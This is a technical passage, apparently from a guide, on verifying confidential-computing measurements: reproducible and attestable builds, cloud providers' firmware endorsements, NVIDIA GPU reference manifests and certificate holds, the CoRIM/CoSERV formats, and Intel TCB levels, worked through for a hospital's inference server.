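Pinning removes a different source of variation. A recipe that installs the latest version of a library can produce a different image next week. A lock file that lists the hash of every package prevents this. The package manager Nix also pins compilers and other build tools. But Arko and Asad (2026) point out in *Kettle* that identical inputs do not guarantee identical output, because a compiler can still write the time into its result, so the builder also needs deterministic tools. Arko and Asad use StageX, a toolchain designed for this, to build the program in their own VM image.

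The 115 projects offer some evidence that the choice of build tool affects reproducibility. Excluding academic prototypes, *They don't care about this* reproduced 3 of the 7 projects that used Nix, Bazel or Yocto, 4 of the 20 that used Docker, and 3 of the 57 with no identifiable build system. The difference is statistically significant, but seven projects is a small group, and teams that care about reproducibility are probably more likely to choose such tools.

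A repeatable build also helps with mutual verification, where an image cannot contain its own hash. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) shows that two Nitro Enclaves can verify each other without an outside list. Each enclave reconstructs the other's source code, rebuilds its image, and computes the expected PCR0 to PCR2 itself. This works only if every measured byte of the rebuilt image matches the original.

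### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a measurement doesn't match, the operator should find out why before adding the new value to the allow-list, because an innocent change and an attack look the same at this point.

On SEV-SNP there is no log for the launch measurement, so the operator has to work backwards:

1. Compare the hashes of the firmware and boot files with the archived ones.
2. If they agree, recompute the digest for every plausible machine configuration. Four sizes, three processor models and two feature values need only 24 runs. If one of them matches, it identifies the setting that changed.
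3. If none of them matches, use the calculator's `--dump-vmsa` option to write out the expected processor state, and compare it with what the hypervisor sets.
4. If the cause is still unknown, treat the image as modified.

Runtime registers are easier because the operator can replay the guest's event log. If the result differs from the signed register, the log is incomplete or altered, and its entries prove nothing. If it agrees, the operator compares the log with one from a known good boot, entry by entry. In this example with invented values, one register covers three events:

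| Event | Expected digest | Reported digest | Expected register | Reported register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | a1f0 | a1f0 | 5c22 | 5c22 |
| Command line | 77be | d403 | 91aa | 0e6f |
| Initial RAM disk | 3c9d | 3c9d | e7b8 | 4419 |

The first difference is at the command line, and the register stays different from then on, even though the RAM disk is unchanged. The operator should still read the rest of the log, since a second change could follow.

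Next, the operator looks at what the event measured. The register protects the event's digest but not the description beside it, so the operator should hash the supposed command line and check that the result is d403. If only the disk's root hash changed in the text, the change came from the disk build, and comparing the two disks file by file will usually show which package or timestamp changed. A difference in the virtual hardware tables points to a change on the host, such as a new hypervisor version or a different number of processors.

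*They don't care about this* describes a rebuild of version 0.0.25 of Secret VM, a confidential VM product. The rebuild reproduced the SEV-SNP measurement. On TDX, MRTD and one runtime register matched, but the other three runtime registers did not. The researchers had modified the measurement tool's command, but they had used the same command on the official release, so the change probably didn't cause the mismatch. The developers did not reply, and the mismatch remains unexplained.

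### When nobody outside can rebuild the image

Some software will never pass a public rebuild. The inference server's vendor may refuse to publish the source, or the build may include a signature from a key that nobody else holds. Sometimes making a build reproducible takes too much work. The Debian project took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and 2% of the packages in its 2023 release were still not reproducible.

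Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose to run the build once, inside an attested environment, and have the hardware sign a record of what went in and what came out:

1. A build server starts a fresh enclave from a public image.
2. A small program in the enclave, the enclave client, opens a sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions.
3. The sandbox reports a hash of everything it downloaded, and the client refuses to change that hash later.
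4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished file.
5. The client requests an attestation that covers the enclave's image, the source hash and the output hash, and a public log records it.

The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run any code. Without it, a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless project.

Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves. It built five Debian packages that are still not reproducible, along with the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, without changes to their source code. The times below leave out about 42 seconds to start each enclave:

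| Build | Sandbox on an ordinary server | Sandbox in an enclave | Hardened sandbox in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoVim | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| All 11 test projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |

NeoVim built faster in the enclave, perhaps because the enclave keeps all its files in memory. The hardened sandbox intercepts every system call, which explains most of its slowdown. Even a 62% longer build matters little for a monthly release, but the choice of sandbox matters more for a team that builds on every code change.

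An attestable build still requires trusting the hardware to run the enclave correctly and produce attestations that nobody can forge. On Nitro Enclaves, this means trusting AWS, which may also host the service. The compiler and libraries must be free of malicious code, because a build made with a malicious compiler would still be attested. If researchers later break the build machine's firmware, everyone has to reject the files built on it until the owner rebuilds them. Data leaks from the enclave matter less because the build depends on integrity, not secrecy.

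The verifier also needs a reference value for the build enclave itself, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first build image reproducible but leave that for later. Arko and Asad have done it in Kettle, a build system that runs in confidential VMs on AMD and Intel processors. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's VM image from public source, compute its launch measurement, and add that to an allow-list. But Kettle has no inner sandbox yet, so it offers less protection against a hostile build script.

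If a project is reproducible, its owner can combine the two methods by running the same build on machines from different makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all three produce the same file, a customer needs only one of the makers to be trustworthy, and doesn't need to know which. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes an approach that needs no trusted hardware, in which the builder supplies a mathematical proof that a particular compiler produced a particular binary from a particular source. Hugenroth and colleagues consider such proofs generally heavy and slow.

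For closed software, an attestable build shows the hospital that the running image came from source code with a certain hash, but the hospital still can't read that code. The hash becomes useful once an auditor has examined the source under a confidentiality agreement and signed a report that includes the same hash. The auditor doesn't have to rebuild the software, and the company can't ship something else unnoticed. The builder should also run the measurement calculator inside the attested environment and include the resulting digest in the signed record. Otherwise the record covers only a disk or kernel file, and the hospital still has to work out the matching launch measurement.

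## Accepting guest firmware that the cloud provider supplies

In the previous section, the hospital chose its own guest firmware. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared confidential VMs on the largest clouds, Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google Cloud, and found that none of them let customers supply firmware. Only AWS published what an outsider needs to rebuild its firmware.

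On these clouds, the launch measurement covers firmware that the provider chose, and the reference value usually has to come from the provider too. Later measurements also depend on the firmware because it runs first. On TDX, for example, the firmware records the kernel's hash in a runtime register. Malicious firmware could start a modified kernel but record the approved kernel's hash, and the verifier would not detect the change.

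The provider also decides when the firmware changes. Google upgrades it when a VM resets, so a VM that passed appraisal on Monday can restart overnight with a firmware measurement that the hospital has never seen.

### What each provider publishes

Google publishes a launch endorsement file for each firmware release. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, the file contains a hash of the firmware binary, a build number, a timestamp and, for each platform, an SVN and the expected launch measurements. The AMD list has one measurement for each number of virtual processors. The TDX list has one for each memory size, because Google's MRTD covers a page that describes the VM's memory. The customer therefore doesn't have to calculate a digest for every machine size. Google signs the file with an endorsement key and signs that key's certificate with its root key.

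Anyone can download the firmware binary, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that its source was closed, so nobody outside Google can rebuild it. Even recomputing the launch measurement from the binary takes some work. In *AMD SEV-SNP Launch Measurement Verification*, a post on Google's developer forum, staaason points out that the public calculators support QEMU and AWS, while Google uses its own virtual machine monitor. Google does publish sample code showing how it derives the values.

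Microsoft handles containers and whole VMs separately. Its confidential containers run inside a utility VM, which consists of a guest operating system and an agent that enforces the customer's container policy. Microsoft signs a file containing the utility VM's launch measurement and places it where the container can read it. According to the documentation of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, verifiers should compare that measurement with the one in the hardware report. The framework identifies the signer by a did:x509 name, which refers to the signer's certificate chain. The framework's members can vote to trust a signer or individual measurements.

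The sample token in Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* has two version fields named `x-ms-sevsnpvm-guestsvn`, which are easy to confuse. The one among the hardware report's claims is 2, and the one inside the utility VM's endorsement is 100. A policy that requires at least 100 has to read the field inside the endorsement, because the other field would fail the check on every machine.

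Azure's confidential VMs contain a paravisor, which Oo's *OpenHCL* describes as firmware that runs inside the guest at a higher privilege level. It supplies a vTPM and emulated devices so that Windows and older versions of Linux can run without full support for confidential computing. On the AMD machines that Eisoldt and colleagues examined, the guest could not request a hardware report itself. The paravisor requested one at boot and stored it in the vTPM. To get fresh evidence, a verifier has to request a signature from the vTPM and check that the stored report contains a hash linked to the vTPM's key.

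Microsoft signs this firmware too, and the hash of its ID key appears in the AMD report. Constellation, a system that runs clusters of confidential VMs, checks that hash and some of the version numbers, as its *Obtain current Azure SNP ID key digest & firmware versions* explains. Microsoft has since open-sourced a newer paravisor, OpenHCL, and a post on its Windows OS Platform Blog describes developing support for Azure's TDX machines in the open. But customers need more than the source code. According to Constellation, Azure's firmware will count as verifiable once Azure supplies reproducible builds based on OpenHCL.

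AWS relies on rebuilding instead of a signed endorsement. In a public repository, Amazon publishes its changes to edk2, the open-source project that most virtual firmware comes from, along with a Nix build. A customer builds the firmware and passes it to the calculator from the previous section:

```
nix-build --pure
./sev-snp-measure.py --mode snp --vcpus=4 --vmm-type=ec2 \
  --ovmf=ovmf_img.fd
```

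The customer has to remember to check the launch measurement, because the steps in AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* cover only AMD's certificates and the report's signature. Someone who follows them has confirmed that the processor is genuine but has not compared the measurement with anything.

| Arrangement | What the provider signs | Key | Version field | Can an outsider rebuild it? |
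|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google confidential VMs | A file of expected measurements | Endorsement key under Google's root | An SVN for each platform | No, but the binary is public |
| Microsoft confidential containers | A file with the utility VM's measurement | A Microsoft key, named by its certificate chain | Guest SVN inside the endorsement | No |
| Microsoft confidential VMs on AMD | The firmware's identity block | Microsoft's ID key, whose hash is in the report | SVNs in the report | No |
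| AWS confidential VMs | No firmware endorsement | None | None, only the repository's releases | Yes |

### Checking a Google endorsement

Suppose the hospital runs a TDX VM with 16 GB of memory on Google Cloud. The procedure below follows Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* and adds a minimum version and a record. The digests and version numbers are invented.

1. **Obtain the endorsement.** The verifier reads MRTD from the evidence, here c41e, and downloads the endorsement from Google's public storage, where the file's name is the measurement itself. If no such file exists, the verifier stops.
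2. **Check the chain.** The verifier takes the signing certificate from the endorsement and checks that Google's root key signed it. The hospital should have saved the root certificate beforehand, so that an attacker can't supply a false one along with a false endorsement. The verifier then checks the signature on the file's contents.
3. **Match the digest for this configuration.** The endorsement lists 3b7d for 8 GB, c41e for 16 GB and 90f2 for 32 GB. The reported value matches the entry for 16 GB. A report of 90f2 would also indicate Google's firmware, but on a machine of the wrong size, which someone should look into.
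4. **Enforce a minimum version.** The endorsement's SVN for TDX is 7 and the hospital's minimum is 6, so the firmware passes.
5. **Record the result.** The hospital stores the evidence, the endorsement, the SVN and the time. It also downloads the firmware binary, checks that its hash matches the one in the endorsement, and keeps a copy.

The certificate's position in step 2 is a known weakness in the format. The engineer who designed the format writes in *gce tcb verifier* that putting the certificate inside the signed contents was a bad choice. The verifier has to parse the contents before it can authenticate them, so an attacker could exploit a bug in the parser.

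Google's command-line tool automates most of this procedure. According to Google, it extracts MRTD, fetches the endorsement, checks the signature and compares the measurement. Google does not list a minimum-version check, so the hospital must enforce one separately. Otherwise a malicious host could downgrade the VM to an old signed release. For this check, the hospital must take the SVN from the endorsement, because the vTPM's register 0 keeps its value when Google upgrades the firmware.

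The same guide includes a test that the evidence comes from the customer's own VM. Google's host puts a hash of the project number, zone and instance number into MROWNER, and a tool recomputes the hash. This stops another customer from passing off their VM as the hospital's, but it doesn't stop Google from doing so, because Google controls the host. The tool reads the three identifiers from a Google service that the VM can reach, so a remote verifier should take them from the hospital's own records instead.

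### What a valid endorsement proves

After all five steps, the hospital knows that someone with Google's signing key listed this measurement as Google firmware, with this version number. The signature doesn't show what the code does or which source code it was built from, so in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg (2024) also ask for available source code and a reproducible build.

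A provider's statement about its own firmware is still useful against attackers other than the provider. A rogue administrator, or an outsider who has broken into the hypervisor, may control the host without access to the signing key. If either alters the firmware, the measurement changes and no valid endorsement will match it. Eisoldt and colleagues also describe joint projects, such as drug development by several companies, in which the participants distrust one another but regard the cloud provider as neutral. For them, the provider's statement about its firmware may be enough.

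An endorsement also commits the provider publicly. If researchers later find a back door in a signed binary, the provider can't easily deny having approved it. This only works if someone other than the provider keeps a copy, which is why step 5 includes the download.

Google's format also lets the host hand the endorsement directly to the guest along with AMD's certificates, so a special build for one customer would never have to appear in public storage. A verifier can partly close this gap by fetching every endorsement from public storage, but Google controls the storage and could remove the file afterwards. A public log is harder to alter unnoticed. Microsoft runs one for its software signatures and gives firmware updates as an example of what the log records.

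The argument against accepting endorsements is that many customers use confidential VMs so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider. Eisoldt and colleagues point to the US CLOUD Act, which lets authorities compel a provider to disclose customers' data. A provider that had to comply could, at least technically, sign firmware that copies the data out. Microsoft is in an especially strong position because it can build the firmware, endorse it and verify it through its own attestation service. That service runs in an SGX enclave, but its source is closed, so customers can only compare the enclave's measurement with a value from Microsoft.

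Some customers cannot accept guest firmware supplied by the cloud provider. Gematik, which certifies digital health systems in Germany, requires several kinds of health service to have technical measures that prevent infrastructure providers from accessing their cryptographic keys. A hospital under such a rule would have trouble arguing that it complies if only the provider can inspect the firmware.

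France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has made the clearest official request for change. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) asks providers for open-source VM firmware that the hardware measures, and for either the freedom to customise it or at least reproducible builds. It applies the same standard to the vTPM. ANSSI says customers cannot attest every step of a confidential VM's boot on current clouds. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) mentions such recommendations from more than one national agency, but ANSSI's is the only one it cites.

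Critics disagree about how useful confidential VM services are once the customer trusts the provider. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, there is no point in using them. ANSSI advises against relying on them if the provider may be hostile, but still recommends turning confidential VMs on as an extra layer of defence. ANSSI's advice seems more practical, since a rogue administrator or a compromised hypervisor is a real threat even at an honest provider.

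### The alternatives and their costs

**Bringing one's own firmware** removes the provider's code from the launch measurement. Tools for doing this are improving. IGVM, a file format from Microsoft, packages firmware with the details a hypervisor needs to launch it, such as which pages to measure. QEMU's *Independent Guest Virtual Machine (IGVM) support* explains that this lets the builder calculate the launch measurement when creating the file. *edk2 goes igvm* (2026) reports that OVMF, the open-source firmware for virtual machines, recently gained initial support for the format. Wilke and Scopelliti's *SNPGuard* (2024) provides open-source tools for attesting a VM on AMD hardware without a provider's closed components.

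The hospital also needs a host that will load its firmware. ANSSI suggests bare-metal servers, where the customer runs the hypervisor too, but warns that a secure design takes expert engineering. The hospital would have to track firmware vulnerabilities and issue its own fixes. It might also lose features that depend on the provider's software inside the VM, such as automatic configuration on first boot.

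**Insisting on rebuildable firmware** is cheaper but narrows the choice of machines. AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* lists three supported machine families, none with a GPU, so the hospital could not run its GPU inference server there. On shared hardware, SEV-SNP is available in two regions and adds 10% to the hourly on-demand price.

AWS's launch measurement also covers only the firmware. To measure the kernel, a customer would have to use a vTPM that runs outside the VM under AWS's control. So although AWS's firmware is the most transparent of the three, the customer can't attest the operating system independently of AWS. On Google's TDX machines, the hardware registers cover the kernel, but closed firmware writes the measurements to them.

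Smaller providers may use different firmware for different products. VPSBG, a hosting company, publishes instructions for rebuilding the firmware behind its measured-boot service, where the launch measurement also depends on the customer's kernel image. The instructions do not apply to its standard SEV-SNP servers, which use different firmware, so a customer has to check which product a published build is for.

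**Pinning known digests**, which is an exact-hash rule for firmware, works on any cloud. It rejects a new release, even one with a valid endorsement, until the hospital approves it, so there is an outage whenever approval is slower than the rollout. Suppose that the hospital has 20 VMs, each of which restarts once a week on a staggered schedule, and that approving a release takes two days. If every restart installs the new firmware, about six VMs will be locked out before the approval arrives:

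$$20 \times \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 5.7$$

The provider chooses the firmware, so the hospital can't end the outage by going back to the old release, as it could with its own software. It can get some warning by restarting a small test VM every day and raising an alert when the digest changes. AWS gives 14 days' notice of maintenance on shared hosts, but that notice may not cover new guest firmware.

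How much the two-day delay helps depends on how closely someone examines the release in that time. Someone can rebuild AWS's firmware and read the changes. The hospital can compare Google's binary with the previous one, or ask other customers whether they received the same digest, but few hospitals could find a well-hidden back door that way. If nobody will examine the release, it makes more sense to accept any endorsed firmware above the minimum SVN, keep the binaries, and use pinning only for data that can wait.

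## Using vendor manifests for GPUs and network cards

A customer can calculate the measurement of a guest image that it builds, and AWS's customers can do the same for their guest firmware. Nobody outside NVIDIA can do this for a GPU, because the firmware is closed and the measurements also cover the card's fuses and its hardware state after start-up, which a customer couldn't derive from source code. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, lists the lack of public specifications among the main obstacles to understanding it.

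The hospital therefore depends on NVIDIA's signed manifests, also called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). It needs two for each GPU, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version.

The name "driver manifest" is misleading because NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module and found that the manifest check still passed. A reply explains that the kernel driver loads firmware onto the GPU's microcontrollers, and that the GPU measures this firmware.

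The kernel driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU, so a malicious driver could expose the patient's notes. The hospital has to make sure the guest image's measurements cover the driver, for instance by keeping it on the read-only system disk. Google Cloud also recommends turning on Secure Boot, which blocks GPU drivers that the Linux distribution hasn't signed.

### From a version number to a result

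Suppose the hospital's H100 runs driver 535.104.05 and VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01. NVIDIA's software development kit (SDK) performs the whole lookup automatically, in roughly these steps:

1. The verifier reads both versions from the GPU's signed report, which contains 64 measurement records and a separate block of version data.
2. It builds two manifest IDs. The driver's is `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, in which GH100 is the chip. The VBIOS's is `NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001`, which ends in the version number without its dots. The codes in the middle distinguish models of card.
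3. It requests each ID from NVIDIA's manifest service and decodes the file. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows the request with an API key from a developer account.
4. It checks that the file has the right structure, that its certificates lead to a root certificate the verifier already holds, and that the signature is valid. It also asks NVIDIA's revocation service about each certificate, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).
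5. It checks that the version written in each manifest is the one that the GPU reported.
6. It compares the measurements.

GPU manifests use an XML format called a software identification (SWID) tag. Each entry has an index, a flag that marks it as active or inactive, the number of permitted alternatives, and the hashes, starting with `Hash0`. The verifier combines the active entries from both files. If both have an active entry at the same index, it reports a conflict because it can't determine which applies.

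Here is part of a comparison, with invented values:

| Index | Manifest with an active entry | Permitted values | Reported value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | VBIOS | 5a1c | 5a1c | Match |
| 7 | Driver | 20be, 8d47 | 8d47 | Match |
| 12 | Neither | None | c9f3 | Not compared |
| 20 | VBIOS | 61d0 | 7e15 | Mismatch |

The mismatch at index 20 is enough to fail the GPU, and NVIDIA's `measres` claim would then be "fail". For each manifest, separate claims cover the fetch, signature, certificates and version match. For its older remote-verifier format, NVIDIA also documents claims that list each mismatched index with the expected and reported values. An operator should log these details wherever the verifier provides them.

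The verifier chooses the manifest by the version that the GPU reports, so an old driver passes against its own manifest unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest. The hospital's policy should therefore list the pairs of driver and VBIOS versions it accepts, and compare them with the version claims in the result.

### When the check fails

The table below combines NVIDIA's claims with the error codes and advice in its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The codes come from the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which verifies evidence on a customer's behalf.

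| Failure | Sign in the claims | NRAS error code | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manifest for the installed version | The "RIM fetched" claim is false | 5009, or 5008 if the download failed | Install a version that has one |
| Expired manifest certificate | Certificate status is "expired" | 4011 | Update to a version with a valid certificate |
| Revoked manifest certificate | Certificate status is "revoked" | 5002 | Move to an unrevoked version |
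| Manifest for another version | The "version match" claim is false | None listed | Look for an old local file |
| Both manifests active at one index | The "no conflict" claim is false | 4009 | Try another pair of versions and tell NVIDIA |
| Different measurement | `measres` is "fail" | None listed | Reset the GPU, reload the driver and retry |

NRAS returns an empty claim along with any of these error codes. A policy that rejects only when `measres` equals "fail" would accept the empty result, so it should require "success". Codes 4011 and 5002 can also refer to the GPU's own certificate, in which case NVIDIA advises replacing the device. The separate claims for each certificate chain show which chain failed.

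Manifests are sometimes missing. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a developer considering an H200 GPU pointed to a VBIOS version, 96.00.9D.00.02, for which the service had no manifest. It did have one for a newer version. The service publishes a list of all its IDs, so an operator can check for both manifests before buying a card or installing an update. Writing a private manifest from the values the GPU reports would be a poor substitute, for the same reason as copying a guest image's measurement from its first boot.

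According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the command-line verifier reads the driver manifest from a default path on the local disk if the operator doesn't name a file. After a driver update, that path may still hold the previous version's manifest, which would cause a version mismatch.

The verifier can also stop working even if the GPU has not changed. NVIDIA's *Releases* records an August 2025 change in how clients authenticate to the revocation service. The change was not backward compatible, and customers who use the feature need version 2.6.2 or later of nvTrust, NVIDIA's attestation software.

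### Measurement mismatches without an attack

A mismatch can mean that someone has altered the GPU, but it can also have more ordinary causes. The driver or VBIOS may be an unsupported version, or the GPU may be in developer-tools mode, which production policies should reject anyway.

Repairs can cause mismatches as well. On some GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements have changed. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers before 550.127.05 don't recognise the repair as legitimate, so attestation fails. The advisory lists five affected versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113. Upgrading the driver fixes the problem.

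NVIDIA suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the failure isn't a breach. But the advisory can't prove that a particular GPU was repaired. The hospital should ask the machine's owner for the repair record, or keep the GPU out of service until it passes with a newer driver.

The mismatch at index 9 on Google Cloud has no such explanation. Google, which says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA, still listed it as a known issue in early December 2026. In one user's results, the signature, certificates, manifests and versions all passed, and only index 9 failed. The same wrong value came back 11 days later, so random corruption is unlikely. Stopping the VM completely and starting it again works around the problem, but rebooting from inside the guest does not.

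It is better for the operator to keep rejecting the GPU and automate the stop and restart, with an alert if the second attempt also fails. Ignoring index 9 or adding the mismatched value to the allow-list would get the service running sooner, but either would be a mistake as long as nobody outside the two companies knows what index 9 measures. Stopping and restarting takes the server offline, so the hospital needs spare capacity or users who can wait.

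### Certificates on hold

NVIDIA withdraws a driver or VBIOS version by revoking the certificate in its manifest. The manifest and its signature don't change, so only a verifier that checks revocation will detect the withdrawal. This is how NVIDIA handles the problem of outdated endorsements described in the first section.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential-computing mode. A combination can be marked CERTHOLD in the matrix's RIM status column. In the certificate system that NVIDIA uses, a hold is a temporary revocation that the issuer can later lift or make permanent. Customers can't tell from the status why a combination is on hold.

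By default, NVIDIA's command-line verifier stops if a certificate is on hold. The `--allow_hold_cert` option lets it continue. The claims include a warning whenever a certificate is on hold, but a relying party that reads only the overall outcome could miss it.

A policy should reject held manifests by default, because NVIDIA has suspended its statement about the versions they cover. If stopping the service would do more harm than accepting a held manifest, the hospital can make an exception, but it should first ask NVIDIA why the manifest is on hold. The exception should name one pair of versions and expire after a few days. Leaving `--allow_hold_cert` on permanently is much riskier, because it would also accept the next version that NVIDIA puts on hold, perhaps for a serious flaw. The policy should make no exceptions for manifests that NVIDIA has permanently revoked.

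Checking the RIM status before a firmware update is important because some updates are irreversible. NVIDIA doesn't support returning to Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after installing 1.8.0. NVIDIA's release notes list 1.8.0 as the minimum for using a single H100 or H200 with a confidential VM in its 580-series release. A hospital that installs 1.8.0 and then finds that the new firmware's manifest is on hold can't go back to the old firmware.

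Cached revocation data also needs an age limit. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that stores manifests and OCSP data for sites with little or no internet access. If Trust Outpost refreshes the data once a day, a version that NVIDIA revokes just after a refresh will keep passing appraisal for nearly 24 hours.

### What the indexes measure

The entries in a GPU manifest have names like "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1", and developers have asked on NVIDIA's forum which component each one covers. NVIDIA's documentation gives only broad categories: hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, initialisation states, runtime states, driver microcode, and signed proprietary data. It doesn't say which index belongs to which category, and neither does the forum reply about driver firmware.

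NVIDIA is more open about its network cards than about its GPUs. For the ConnectX-8, it publishes a table that describes each index and shows whether the manifest includes it. Index 3, for example, is a hash of the server maker's firmware configuration, so if that value changed, an operator would know to ask the server maker. An operator who finds a mismatch at index 9 on a GPU has no comparable table to consult.

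Most customers are worried about a compromised build or a stolen signing key, and this opacity makes both harder to detect. It also slows down routine diagnosis. Better documentation wouldn't help a customer who thinks NVIDIA itself is malicious, because NVIDIA designs the GPU and issues the certificate for its identity key. That customer shouldn't use the GPU at all.

If the vendor published a map of the indexes, it would help with diagnosis without revealing any source code. Until the vendor does, the hospital can save every manifest it uses and compare copies with other customers, as it can with a cloud provider's firmware.

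### CoRIM and the ConnectX-7

The hospital may not need to attest its network card. Gu and colleagues explain that a confidential VM normally treats the card as untrusted and encrypts traffic before sending it there. But an operator who wants to detect altered card firmware across a fleet does need reference values, and NVIDIA uses a different format for these cards.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a compact binary format, optionally signed, that any maker can use for reference values and endorsements. A CoRIM file contains one or more module descriptions (CoMIDs), which consist mainly of "triples". A reference-values triple names an environment, such as a model of network card, and lists the measurements expected there. It can include minimum version numbers as well as exact hashes.

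Draft 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in working-group last call, the final round of comments before the group sends a document on for approval. It is meant to become an IETF standard, but products already use earlier drafts.

The IETF's wiki uses the manifest for the ConnectX-7 network card, firmware version 28.39.4082, as an example. In April 2025, this was the only NVIDIA product whose manifests used CoRIM. The manifest has one reference-values triple with five measurements. The first is the four bytes 00 00 00 01, and the other four are SHA-512 hashes.

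NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now defines the first value, which the wiki calls undocumented, as the version of the measurement block. The version number's lowest byte comes first, so the value means 1.0.0. A verifier that reads the bytes in the opposite order gets 0.0.1. The four hashes cover the card's four levels of boot firmware.

The triple describes its environment only as "vendor: NVIDIA", with no class identifier to specify the product. The product's name appears in the identifiers of the surrounding file, but CoRIM is designed for each triple to make sense by itself. Under the draft's matching rules, an attribute missing from the triple places no limit on what the triple matches. If a verifier loads several such manifests into one database, ConnectX-7 values could therefore apply to any NVIDIA device. The wiki's remedy is to create an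 identifier from the product name and the card's PCI device number.

The file also begins with two outer tags, numbered 500 and 502, which mark the type of data that follows. Draft 7 removed them, so a tool written for later drafts may not read the file. The wiki converts the file to text, deletes the tags and converts it back. NVIDIA tells users to cut off the first six bytes, which has the same effect because each tag takes three bytes. The signature stays valid because it doesn't cover the tags. But a script that always cuts six bytes will corrupt any file without the tags, so it should check for them first.

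Finding the signer's certificate also takes extra work, because its address and hash are inside the signed contents, in a field for dependent manifests. Google's endorsement format has the same weakness. The wiki recommends putting the whole certificate chain in the signature's header instead.

Other products depart from the drafts in their own ways. NVIDIA says that the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, follows a draft from another standards body, the Trusted Computing Group. The card stores its firmware hashes under an identifier reserved for a different structure.

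Each of these problems takes only a few lines of code to solve, but someone has to write, test and maintain those lines for every product. Some of this code runs before the signature check, on data an attacker could have supplied. It will still be needed for a while after the standard is approved, because cards with old firmware will need their old manifests unless NVIDIA issues new ones.

### Getting reference values from many vendors

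Even with a shared file format, a verifier still needs to know where to get the files. According to another page on the IETF's wiki, each vendor's distribution service follows its own scheme, which creates work for anyone who has to support several. Makers can push reference values into the open-source verifier Veraison through an interface, but the wiki reports finding no standard way for a verifier to request them.

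NVIDIA's service has two operations, one to list the manifest IDs and one to fetch a single file. The client can't request a format, so it must read a field in the response to learn whether the file is SWID or CoRIM. The response also has no cache instructions, so each client decides how long to keep a copy.

Using another company's verifier may not remove the dependence on NVIDIA. In the architecture Intel describes for its Trust Authority service, NRAS verifies the GPU's evidence against NVIDIA's manifests. If NVIDIA's services are down, the hospital may be unable to attest its GPUs even if Intel's service is working.

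*Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoSERV, the main proposal for a common interface, and rules for using it over the web. A verifier can request reference values by describing the environment, for example a class of network card, or by giving a manifest's exact ID. The second method resembles NVIDIA's current lookup. To offer the first, a service would have to add the class identifier that the ConnectX-7 file lacks.

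Each CoSERV response includes the original query, so the verifier can detect when a cache has returned the response to a different query. CoSERV also allows aggregators, which collect values from several makers and supply them together. The verifier can trust the aggregator completely, or also request the makers' original files and check the collection against them. If the hospital's cloud provider ran the aggregator, the hospital should have its verifier check the original files, because otherwise the provider could substitute its own reference values for NVIDIA's.

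CoSERV is at an earlier stage than CoRIM. Its draft 7, from July 2026, was still a working-group document. An operator who builds a verifier now will need a separate adapter for each vendor. The operator should keep these adapters separate from the appraisal policy so that a change in one vendor's service doesn't require new rules.

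## Setting the minimum security level for the processor

The policy sets minimum security version numbers for processor firmware, whereas a GPU's manifest contains hashes. This works only if the chip maker raises a number with every important fix and a machine can't report false numbers. Each assumption has failed at least once on AMD processors.

Setting the minimum takes more work for AMD processors than for Intel ones. Intel publishes signed data that converts a platform's version numbers into a status, and the policy's owner chooses which statuses to accept. AMD's reports contain only the version numbers, so the owner has to read AMD's security bulletins and write the minimums by hand.

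### From version numbers to an Intel status

Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post on Intel's forum, defines a TCB level as a list of components with a security version number for each. According to Intel's *PCS V3 V4 migration guide*, Intel publishes a sorted list of levels for each type of processor. The verifier starts at the newest level and works down until it finds one where every number on the platform is at least as high as the number in the list. (One of the TDX numbers is an exception and has to match exactly.)

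Suppose a host has microcode 12, TDX module 5 and module loader 3, and Intel's list looks like this, with invented values:

| Level | Microcode | TDX module | Module loader | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 11 | 6 | 3 | UpToDate |
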